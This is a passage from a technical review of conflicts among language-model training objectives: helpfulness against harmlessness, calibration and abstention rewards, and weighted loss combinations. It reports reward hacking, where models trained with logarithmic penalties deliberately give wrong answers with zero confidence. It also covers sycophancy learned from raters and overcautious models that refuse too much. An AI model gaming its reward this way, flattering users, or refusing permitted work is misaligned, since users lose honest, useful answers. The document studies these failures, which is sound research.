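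Retention is a harsher measure than it looks. If the helpful-only and harmless-only models always disagree about which of two answers is better, one of them is right every time. The denominator is then the whole test set, and retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. On dangerous requests, for example, retention was 0.43 and accuracy was 42%. Retention was also low, at 0.24, on a set of instruction-following comparisons designed to trick the scorer. The mixed models were right on 21% of these and the helpful-only models on 23%, so mixing lost little of what helpfulness training taught. Retention was low mostly because the harmless-only models scored 74%.

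Tanwar and Atanasova attribute that 74% to greater robustness against deceptive answers, but the harmless-only models may instead tend to reject answers that look good. On easy comparisons of instruction-following, these models picked the better answer only 18% of the time. In the trick set, the worse answer looks better on the surface, so a model with this tendency would do well.

To locate the conflict between the two objectives inside the networks, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each objective's data and set them to zero. In the harmless-only models, this cut accuracy from 99% to 71% on one set of prompts that should be refused, and raised it from 6% to 33% on the innocent questions. The helpful-only models changed in the opposite direction. They conclude that these neurons promote their own objective and often suppress the other.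 But all the accuracies moved towards 50%, as they would after any damage that made the scores noisier. Zeroing the neurons also pushed the scores towards zero.

The evidence on shared neurons is better. The neurons selected for helpfulness and for harmlessness overlapped by about 50% (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with 30% for random sets drawn from the same layers. Zeroing the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on the safety tests and 4.4 points on the others. Zeroing the neurons specific to one objective never lowered it by more than 1.2 points. If the two selections are equally large, a 50% overlap makes the shared group twice the size of each specific group, which isn't enough to explain the larger drops in accuracy.

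Shared neurons could still carry information needed for both objectives. Tanwar and Atanasova tested this by copying the activations of the shared neurons from each single-objective model into the mixed model. They scored a test +1 if both copies changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if the directions were opposite. The average over the eight safety tests was −0.5, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so on those tests the two copies tended to move accuracy in opposite directions. On the chat and reasoning tests, the average was close to zero. Because these scores pool all the model sizes, they can't show whether this effect shrinks in larger models, as the disadvantage of mixing did in SmolLM2.

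### DPO in two stages

Bhandari and colleagues trained a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write answers rather than score them, and ran their two DPO stages in both orders. The HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets supplied helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, up to 9,000 for each objective. HelpSteer2 supplied pairs for verbosity and coherence, and UltraFeedback supplied pairs for instruction following and honesty. Each stage made one pass over its data with $\beta=0.3$ and trained LoRA adapters amounting to about 1% of the model's parameters.

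They scored held-out pairs by margin and accuracy, both measured against the original model. A pair's margin is $\beta$ times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. By definition, the original model has a margin of 0 and an accuracy of 50%. The table gives the average margin, with accuracy in brackets.

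| Dataset and order | First objective after stage 1 | First objective after stage 2 | Second objective after stage 1 | Second objective after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 0.925 (67.0%) | 0.707 (61.4%) | −0.508 (38.1%) | 0.283 (57.8%) |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.731 (66.1%) | 0.228 (55.4%) | −0.362 (41.1%) | 0.609 (59.7%) |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 (86.1%) | 3.776 (80.1%) | −0.005 (51.2%) | 1.023 (59.8%) |
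| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 (66.0%) | 0.720 (57.0%) | −0.363 (45.3%) | 3.780 (83.9%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 14.071 (95.6%) | 16.930 (95.9%) | 0.761 (51.4%) | 1.575 (58.7%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.622 (67.3%) | 1.230 (57.4%) | 1.318 (73.5%) | 13.184 (95.4%) |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 8.195 (85.1%) | 15.114 (87.8%) | 7.471 (84.3%) | 13.572 (86.0%) |
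| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 5.331 (82.4%) | 13.114 (84.1%) | 6.152 (85.8%) | 15.745 (87.9%) |

On HH-RLHF, the second stage of training undid part of the first in both orders. Harmlessness training removed about two thirds of the helpfulness margin, and helpfulness training removed about a quarter of the harmlessness margin. In both cases, the margin for the first objective stayed above the original model's. Harmlessness training affected the helpfulness pairs unevenly. Of these pairs, 39% gained on a per-token version of the margin, and the largest losses were among those on which the model had been most confident.

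"Forgetting" may be the wrong word for this, though. Harmlessness training lowered the helpful margin by 0.503 when it came second and by 0.508 when it came first, before the model had any helpfulness training to forget. Adding the separate first-stage effects predicts a final helpful margin of $0.731-0.508=0.223$, and the two orders ended at 0.228 and 0.283. For harmlessness, the sum is $0.925-0.362=0.563$, and the results were 0.609 and 0.707. The same addition comes within 30% of all sixteen final margins in the table. The two datasets act much as if they shifted the same quantity, in opposite directions on HH-RLHF and in the same direction on UltraFeedback.

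UltraFeedback shows how closely two objectives can agree. Training on instruction following alone raised honesty accuracy to 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for training on honesty itself.

PKU-SafeRLHF is harder to interpret. Its harmless margin rose further during helpfulness training, from 14.1 to 16.9. When harmlessness training came second, it doubled the average helpful margin but cut helpful accuracy from 67.3% to 57.4%. Both can happen if the margins of some pairs rise a lot while those of many others fall below zero. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer sign of damage. This seems right, because a developer who wants a generally helpful model has little use for very large margins on a few pairs.

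Each run used one random seed, and with 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points. The small differences between orders may therefore be due to chance. The scores are also based on fixed answers, so they don't show how often the trained models would refuse or comply when writing their own.

### Do the near-zero cosines rule out opposition?

Bhandari and colleagues infer that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of the losses, because the gradients were nearly perpendicular. They measured the cosine between the gradients at five to eight points in each second stage, and the averages for the eight runs were between −0.007 and +0.028.

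The inference is weaker than it appears. They took no cosines in the first stage, where the table shows the opposition most plainly. Training on harmlessness alone pushed helpfulness below the original model, and training on helpfulness alone did the same to harmlessness. Let $M(\theta)$ be the average margin of the objective not in training. Its total change along the path that the parameters take is

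$$M(\theta_{\text{end}})-M(\theta_{\text{start}})=\int \nabla M(\theta)\cdot d\theta.$$

If $M$ falls, the parameters must have moved against its gradient at some point. The same is true of the second stage, when the helpful margin fell by 0.503.

UltraFeedback provides a check on the cosine measurement. In its second stages, the earlier objective gained 6.9 and 7.8 points of margin while the current one gained 6.1 and 9.6, so the two objectives were clearly helping each other. The cosines were still close to zero, at +0.004 and −0.001, so a near-zero cosine on HH-RLHF is not good evidence that the objectives there don't conflict.

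The predicted and measured effects also differ in size. With gradients of equal length, a cosine of −0.007 implies that the previous objective loses 0.7% as much as the current one gains. In the helpful-then-harmless run on HH-RLHF, the previous objective lost 0.503, or 52% of the 0.971 that the current one gained. Unequal gradient lengths or the optimizer's rescaling could account for part of the difference. Sampling noise probably accounts for much of it, since it shrinks measured cosines. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also reports cosines of about 0.006 over all parameters, even where significant correlations existed.

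As a second piece of evidence, Bhandari and colleagues report that the adapters moved nearly perpendicular to the stage 1 adapter during stage 2. They computed this from the raw adapter matrices, which include their values from before training. The stage 1 adapter's length was between 48.8 and 49.4 in every run, whether the stage lasted about 60 steps or 875, which suggests that the adapter consists mostly of those starting values. If so, movement perpendicular to it is weak evidence about what stage 1 taught the model.

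Drift may still have played a part. But the margins are better evidence than the cosines, and on HH-RLHF they show that training on either objective's data worked against the other objective from the first stage on.

### How much comes from the data

Bhandari and colleagues trained the same model, with the same method and number of pairs, on two safety datasets with the same nominal goals. Helpfulness training lowered harmless accuracy to 41.1% on HH-RLHF but raised it to 73.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF. If the goals alone produced the tension, accuracy should have moved in the same direction on both. Differences between the datasets could explain the result. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred helpful answers were mostly benign, and many harmlessness pairs contrasted a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. In HH-RLHF, the harmlessness pairs come from conversations that workers had deliberately steered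 towards harm.

Some disagreements between labels have little to do with the goals themselves. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* sorts conflicting pairs by what the two answers contain. In one pair, both answers are refusals with the same ending, and helpfulness and harmlessness rank them differently only because of the phrasing. Another pair responds to a request for help with a phishing site. One answer is a bare refusal, and the other declines but offers guidance on doing something legitimate. The second gains far more in helpfulness over the first than it loses in harmlessness.

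A third pair of responses is to a request for a senator's home address. The response that gives an address scores 9.6 for helpfulness and −30.3 for harmlessness, while the refusal scores −0.5 and 15.1. The goals themselves conflict here, so better labelling would not remove the conflict.

Reward Consistency Sampling selects pairs on which the objectives favor the same answer, to avoid conflict between them. With DPO, the two losses on such a pair are the same function of the same log-ratio, so their gradients are identical, though gradients from pairs on different prompts can still conflict. The selection would drop the example of the senator's address along with that of the two similar refusals, so the model would not be directly trained on which objective should take priority in cases like the first. Chen and colleagues keep such pairs and alter the gradients instead.

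Larger models lose less from mixing the objectives. The loss fell to about one point in the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 reward models, and a tenfold change in weighting barely affected the 52-billion-parameter model. An unavoidable conflict between the goals would not shrink like that, so much of the loss in small models must come from failing to tell one kind of request from another. These results are for reward models, however. Bai and colleagues' evasive assistants show that a model can still refuse too much even when the reward model it was trained on handles both objectives.

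The evidence suggests that most of the measured tension between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from how developers collect comparisons and from models too small to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The exact share is unknown because none of these experiments varied only the data. The goals themselves probably conflict only when the content the user wants is itself harmful. More data and larger models can help identify those requests, but the developer still has to decide which objective takes priority in them.

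## Honesty and calibration against accuracy and helpfulness

Reinforcement learning on maths and factual questions often uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. Training for accuracy this way works against honesty. It can also damage calibration, but how much depends on how developers write the reward.

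### Guessing and overconfidence

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one ignores the confidence a model states, so nothing in training keeps that confidence accurate. This reward also distorts the probabilities the model gives to its answers. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$ on average, while one that always gives A earns 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of giving A towards 1, although A has only a 60% chance of being right.

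A policy can maximize this reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response, but splitting the probability among several correct responses earns the same expected reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) claims that the best policy always puts all its probability on one response, which its proof doesn't establish. When Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for that paper, the model's average confidence on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

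OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report found in 2023, before reasoning models, that post-training hurt the calibration of a well-calibrated base model. Damani and colleagues, who cite that report, show that a falling calibration error can be misleading. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several paragraphs, training on correctness alone lowered the error from 0.53 to 0.37, mainly because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On six datasets outside the training data, accuracy hardly changed and the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

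### A squared penalty on confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward $R=c-(q-c)^2$ introduced earlier, for correctness $c$ and stated confidence $q$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is never better than an honest attempt.

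Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with training on correctness alone:

| Model and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Same model, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained and tested on maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
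| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

RLCR was less accurate by under one point in each of the four tests on the kind of data used in training. The sampling error with 1,000 HotpotQA test questions is about 1.5 points. The gain in calibration is far too large to be noise, though a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high.

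The RLCR models write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence. Leaving out this analysis at test time raised the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to write one lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### When a wrong answer pays better

The agreement at the optimum depends on the size of the penalty. Let $S(q,c)$ be any proper scoring rule, used as a penalty. If the model always states its true chance, its expected reward changes with $p$ at the rate

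$$1-\left[S(p,1)-S(p,0)\right].$$

The reward favours accuracy at every $p$ only if the bracket never exceeds 1. The squared penalty meets this condition because its bracket is $(1-p)^2-p^2=1-2p$. The logarithmic penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Its bracket is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so it fails the condition.

At $p=0.2$, an honest attempt under the logarithmic penalty earns

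$$0.2+0.2\ln0.2+0.8\ln0.8\approx-0.30.$$

An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0. On any question where the model's chance of success is below about 65%, it does better by failing on purpose in this way than by trying to answer correctly.

A bounded penalty can cause the same problem if its weight is too large. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared penalty is safe only up to a weight of 1. At weight 2, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $2p^2-p$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and one half.

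Models don't always learn to exploit this loophole. Damani and colleagues trained a model on an artificial task, predicting the next draw from an unknown distribution. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the squared penalty gave 34.4% accuracy. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic penalty gave 59.5% accuracy.

Tan and colleagues found clearer cases on ordinary datasets with a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, training on correctness alone gave accuracies of 39% to 53%, depending on the difficulty group. Adding either the logarithmic penalty or the double-weight squared penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero. On a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed, the logarithmic penalty cut accuracy from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on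 hard ones. The larger relative loss on hard questions fits the theory, since those are the questions on which deliberate failure earns more reward. On BigMath, an easier maths set, the damage was much smaller. A logarithmic penalty with a weight of about 0.19 did no visible harm, because it favours deliberate failure only when the chance of success is below 1 in 203.

A model that deliberately gives wrong answers with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated but not honest, because it conceals answers it could have given. Conversely, a model can sincerely report what it believes and still be poorly calibrated, if its beliefs are wrong more often than its confidence implies.

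### Conflict on the way to the optimum

Ma and colleagues argue that training on accuracy and calibration together does harm even when both have the same optimum. For a single prompt, let $p$ now be the average correctness of the model's responses and $\bar q$ their average confidence. Calibration means minimizing a loss $\ell(\bar q,p)$ that increases with $\bar q$ whenever $\bar q>p$. They assume that the model is overconfident, so $\bar q>p$, and that its more confident responses are more often correct. Their theorem gives the inner product of the two directions of improvement as

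$$(\nabla p)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla(-\ell)=-\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\bar q}\,\text{Cov}(c,q)<0.$$

With the inverse of the Fisher matrix $F$, this inner product measures directions by their effect on the model's output probabilities instead of by distance in the parameters. The formula also requires a model that can change the probability of each response separately.

For example, suppose a model chooses equally often between two answers. A is right 60% of the time, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 when it gives it. B is right 30% of the time, and the model states 0.7. Its average accuracy is 0.45 and its average confidence is 0.825. The model can lower its average confidence by giving B more often, which makes it less accurate, or by continuing to give A and learning to state a confidence of 0.6.

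Both results can hold because Damani and colleagues' proof identifies the best final behaviour, which here is always to give A with a confidence of 0.6, while Ma and colleagues' theorem concerns a small step from an overconfident starting point. At that point, the calibration signal may affect both the answer chosen and the stated confidence.

The theorem has a gap, however. Its proof treats the accuracy inside $\ell$ as a fixed target, although accuracy changes as the model does. If $\ell=(\bar q-p)^2$ and $p$ can move, the inner product becomes

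$$2(\bar q-p)\left[\text{Var}(c)-\text{Cov}(c,q)\right].$$

The variance is $p(1-p)$. The covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference is less than 1 for an overconfident model, so the inner product is positive and the conflict disappears. In the example, always giving A narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.375 to 0.35. So the theorem applies to methods that hold the accuracy target fixed during an update, which RLCR doesn't do.

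### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

In Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence $q$. The answer is given the usual correctness reward, and the confidence is given a reward of $-|q-T|$, where the target $T$ is halfway between the correctness of that response and the average correctness of the eight responses sampled for the same prompt. GRPO computes a separate advantage for each reward, and a mask applies each advantage only to its own tokens. The parameters are still shared, so training on the confidence tokens can affect the reasoning indirectly.

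Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over five maths tests:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, asked to state confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, group accuracy as the only target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, own correctness as the only target | 58.7% | 0.138 |
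| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO matched the accuracy of plain GRPO and had the lowest calibration error. RLCR scored 3.9 points below GRPO in its usual format, but only 0.9 points below when the same GRPO model also had to state a confidence. On AIME 2024, the gap in this second comparison was 7.2 points, or about two of the 30 problems. The results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model are stronger evidence that RLCR reduces accuracy. On a maths test of 500 problems, GRPO scored 36.3%, RLCR 28.8% and DCPO 36.5%.

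The confidence reward in DCPO is not a proper scoring rule. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem and can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones, the target for its stated confidence is 0.85 after a right response and 0.35 after a wrong one. The average absolute error is smallest at the median target, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating 0.85 rather than 0.7. Using group accuracy alone as the target would remove this bias, but that version was worse calibrated in tests. DCPO's good results therefore don't follow from its accompanying theory.

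In Damani and colleagues' experiments, however, training on both objectives from the start (RLCR) gave better calibration than separating them, with nearly the same accuracy. For the separate method, they took a model already trained on correctness and applied the squared penalty only to its analysis and confidence tokens. On HotpotQA, this model had 62.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for RLCR. Without that restriction, accuracy fell to zero, because the penalty alone rewards trivial answers given with zero confidence. Unlike DCPO, the separate method introduced calibration only after the model had become overconfident.

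### Why RLCR may slow learning on hard problems

A simpler explanation for RLCR's lost accuracy is its reward. At a stated confidence $q$, a right answer receives $2q-q^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$, a difference of $2q$. Under the plain correctness reward, the difference is always 1. A model that states a confidence of 0.1 on a hard problem therefore gains only 0.2 by solving it. The best final behaviour is the same under both rewards, but RLCR's signal towards it is weak on the problems where the model has most to learn. For an overconfident model at $q=0.9$, the difference is 1.8, so the penalty strengthens the push towards accuracy.

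Some versions of GRPO divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels this difference in scale when all the responses state the same confidence. But this division can cause another problem when every response in a group is wrong. A correctness reward gives no update in that case, while RLCR still ranks the responses by their confidence, and the division can make the differences between their rewards large. The update then acts on the reasoning as well as on the confidence, which DCPO's mask prevents.

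Tan and colleagues tested a range of proper rewards, which makes it possible to check the first explanation. The rewards at one end penalize underconfidence more than equal overconfidence, and those at the other end do the opposite. The table shows how much extra a right answer earns when the stated confidence $q$ is low, calculated from the reward formulas, alongside the Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on the three difficulty groups of DeepMath. None of these runs divided by the standard deviation.

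| Reward | Extra for being right at low $q$ | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Overconfidence-4 | $4.0q$ | 53.2% | 40.5% | 41.7% |
| Overconfidence-1 | $2.6q$ | 52.1% | 38.6% | 40.6% |
| Squared penalty, as in RLCR | $2q$ | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Underconfidence-1 | $1.6q$ | 51.9% | 38.8% | 41.1% |
| Underconfidence-4 | $1.3q$ | 49.5% | 36.1% | 39.1% |
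| Brier-log hybrid | $q$ | 33.1% | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Accuracy mostly falls as the extra reward gets smaller, and it drops sharply for the last scheme. That scheme also has an unbounded penalty for confident mistakes, which could disrupt training by itself. On the other datasets, these rewards differed little in accuracy. Tan and colleagues describe the accuracies as largely similar to those from correctness-only training, which fits every row of the table except the last.

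Moving along the range also adjusted the models' confidence. Models trained towards the overconfident end were generally more overconfident than the others, and the squared penalty gave good calibration on BigMath. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

### Confidence in the model's own probabilities

A model's token probabilities provide a measure of its confidence, so the model doesn't have to state one. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measure confidence as the average log-probability of a response's tokens. They test whether correct responses have higher confidence than incorrect responses to the same question. The area under the curve (AUC) is the share of these correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct response has higher confidence, and it is 0.5 for random ordering.

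They prove that GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, in effect maximizes the average confidence gap between right and wrong responses. A large gap in one pair can therefore offset a negative gap in another. For example, two pairs with gaps of +5 and −1 have a better average than two with gaps of +1 each, but one of them is in the wrong order, with more confidence in the wrong response. Calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO) replaces the gap $t$ with the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-t/\tau})$, where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap. As in DPO, pairs already in the right order by a wide margin have little influence, and the update concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. CAPO also ignores right responses to which the original model assigns very low probability, as these may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which it assigns very high probability.

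On AIME 2025, CAPO raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.78 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 0.54 to 0.79 in a 7-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues report that CAPO's accuracy was similar to or better than GRPO's. When they used confidence to choose among several sampled answers, the larger model solved 23 of the 60 problems from two years of AIME (38.3%) with CAPO and 20 (33.3%) with GRPO.

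These gains are in how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, not in calibration as defined earlier. A model that gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 has a perfect AUC but is badly overconfident. Ranking is enough for deciding which answers to withhold, but a user who reads "98% sure" needs the number to be accurate.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) measured confidence in multiple-choice decisions by the probability of the token that names the chosen option. Before any fine-tuning, 95% to nearly 100% of sampled responses gave this token a probability above 0.99. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite choice, taken from another question, the decision changed in at least 92% of cases and confidence stayed close to 1.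 The final token mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability is of little use for judging whether the reasoning is sound.

On CommonsenseQA, supervised fine-tuning gave the smallest model tested 68.6% accuracy with a calibration error of 7.4 percentage points, while GRPO gave 73.7% and 24.4 points. But the supervised model learned to answer directly and the GRPO model reasoned first, which complicates the comparison of training methods. The reasoning could account for much of the overconfidence, whatever the training method.

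Yaldiz and colleagues then kept GRPO for the reasoning and put a separate loss on the decision token. This loss raises the token's probability when the answer is right and moves all the options' probabilities towards equality when it is wrong. Accuracy stayed at 73.7% and the error fell to 16.0 points. Even at its optimum, this loss leaves some overconfidence. With two options and a 60% chance of being right, the average target for the chosen option's probability is $0.6\times1+0.4\times0.5=0.8$, which is above the calibrated value of 0.6.

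### Rewarding "I don't know"

Training can encourage a model to admit when it doesn't know something by rewarding abstention less than a right answer but more than a wrong one. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns $a$. If the model has probability $p$ of answering correctly, its expected reward for answering is $p$, so abstaining is better whenever $p<a$.

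TruthRL (2025) belongs to a family of such methods that Damani and colleagues describe. They tested one of these methods, with $a=0.5$, and told the trained model to always answer and state its confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, the same as for RLCR, but the calibration error was 0.31 against RLCR's 0.03. A model can learn to admit ignorance in this way without learning calibration, because the reward trains it only to judge whether its chance of success is above one half, and not to distinguish a 55% chance from a 95% chance.

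The two kinds of reward are nonetheless closely related. Tan and colleagues start from a scoring scheme by Adam Kalai and colleagues in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. Attempting pays when $p>t$. Suppose the threshold $t$ varies at random with density $2(1-t)$, and the model attempts a question whenever its stated confidence $q$ exceeds $t$. Its average rewards for right and wrong answers are

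$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2,\qquad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-q^2.$$

These are exactly RLCR's rewards. A model trained with RLCR in effect decides whether to abstain at every possible threshold at once, so it learns a full range of confidence levels.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that abstention rewards are hard to train on. Early in training, a model may solve so few problems that abstaining earns more reward than trying. Once it abstains almost always, it rarely makes the attempts that could lead it to a better option, and the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left on other outcomes. With an abstention reward of $a=0.4$, a 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up abstaining on every training problem.

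Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximizes a weighted sum of logarithms:

$$(1-a)\log P(\text{right})+a\log\big(1-P(\text{wrong})\big).$$

The first term falls steeply as right answers become rare, so it keeps pushing the model to try. With $a=0.4$, the same small model gave right answers 21% of the time and abstained 58% of the time. Arora and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter model with instructions to be cautious to different degrees. On AIME, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of all responses, including abstentions, and lowered right answers by 3.1 percentage points. At that setting, the model must have abstained at least 73% of the time, and at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong.

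The logarithms also change which behaviour is best. Under the simple reward with $a=0.8$, a model with a 20% chance of being right should never answer. Under the new objective, it should answer at a rate of $(1-a)/(1-p)$, or one time in four. Continued practice therefore requires some guessing, although the algorithm may not reach this exact rate because it uses a limited number of samples.

Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with an RLCR model that abstained when its confidence fell below a chosen threshold. At both model sizes, GracefulRL gave more correct answers for the same rate of wrong answers. The result favours training the decision to abstain directly when a developer needs only that decision. It is weaker evidence about calibration, because GracefulRL produces no confidence estimates to compare with RLCR's.

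### Agreeable answers

All these rewards require a known correct answer. Most everyday requests don't have one, so training relies on people's preferences, which can favour an agreeable answer over a true one. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, puts honesty in conflict with approval, which helpfulness scores often measure.

Suppose the user with the headache says that two more tablets will surely be fine. One reply agrees and the other corrects the mistake. Let a rater check the facts with probability $k$ and then choose the true reply. Otherwise, the rater chooses the agreeable reply with probability $s$. The true reply wins with probability

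$$k+(1-k)(1-s).$$

Suppose raters compare a true reply with an agreeable but false one. They check the facts in 20% of comparisons and then always choose the true reply, but when they don't check, they choose the agreeable one 70% of the time. Overall, they choose the true reply 44% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices scores the agreeable reply higher by $\ln(0.56/0.44)\approx0.24$. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of $\beta=0.1$ amplifies this difference, and the optimal model multiplies the original odds of the agreeable reply by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. If raters still chose the agreeable reply 70% of the time without checking, they would have to check at least 29% of comparisons for the true reply to score higher.

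Bai and colleagues' workers preferred responses with broken links, which suggests that raters often don't check. Unchecked comparisons can therefore reward responses that only look helpful, but this finding doesn't show how often they reward agreement with a user's mistaken view. Approval and honesty can also coincide, much as instruction following and honesty did on UltraFeedback.

A calibration reward can't correct this bias if the raters also decide what counts as correct. A model could then learn to predict their approval accurately and state 90% confidence in a false answer that nine raters in ten would accept.

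## Weighted sums of losses and rewards

Most joint training combines objectives in a weighted sum (linear scalarization). RLCR, for example, gives a correctness reward and a calibration penalty equal weight, and doubling the penalty's weight made one model fail on purpose. A developer can apply the weights to the losses, the rewards, the normalized advantages or the mixture of training data, and the same weights can produce different models in each case.

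### Where the weights apply

Training with weighted losses minimizes $\sum_i w_iL_i(\theta)$, where each loss $L_i$ is computed on that objective's own examples. Training with weighted rewards instead combines the rewards for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ into one score, $\sum_i w_ir_i(x,y)$, and uses only that score.

DPO shows how far apart these can be. Suppose judges for two objectives compare the same answers $a$ and $b$, and let $\Delta_i=r_i(x,a)-r_i(x,b)$. As before, $u$ is the scaled log-ratio by which training shifts the model towards $a$. If the weights sum to one, the optimum for the weighted reward and the optimum for the weighted DPO losses are, respectively,

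$$u=w_1\Delta_1+w_2\Delta_2,\qquad \sigma(u)=w_1\sigma(\Delta_1)+w_2\sigma(\Delta_2).$$

Weighting the rewards averages the strengths of the preferences, while weighting the losses averages the judges' votes. For example, if the helpfulness judges mildly prefer $a$ ($\Delta_1=1$, or 73% of votes) and the harmlessness judges overwhelmingly prefer $b$ ($\Delta_2=-6$, or 99.8% of votes), equal weights give $u=-2.5$ for the weighted rewards and $u=-0.55$ for the weighted losses. At $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of $b$ against $a$ by about 70 billion with weighted rewards and by about 235 with weighted losses. Making the harmlessness preference ten times stronger would hardly change the result for weighted losses, because the harmlessness judges' votes are already almost unanimous.

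Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, use weighted DPO losses as a baseline and propose a way to reach the weighted-reward optimum without reinforcement learning. They train a reward model $r_2$ for one objective, then train the language model on comparisons for the other with the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_1}\Big[\beta(s_w-s_l)-w_2\big(r_2(x,y_w)-r_2(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\right)\right].$$

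At the minimum, the expression inside $\sigma$ equals $\Delta_1$, which gives $u=w_1\Delta_1+w_2\Delta_2$ as required. On 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, the method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness at least as well as reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. Zhou and colleagues report that it used about a third as much computation.

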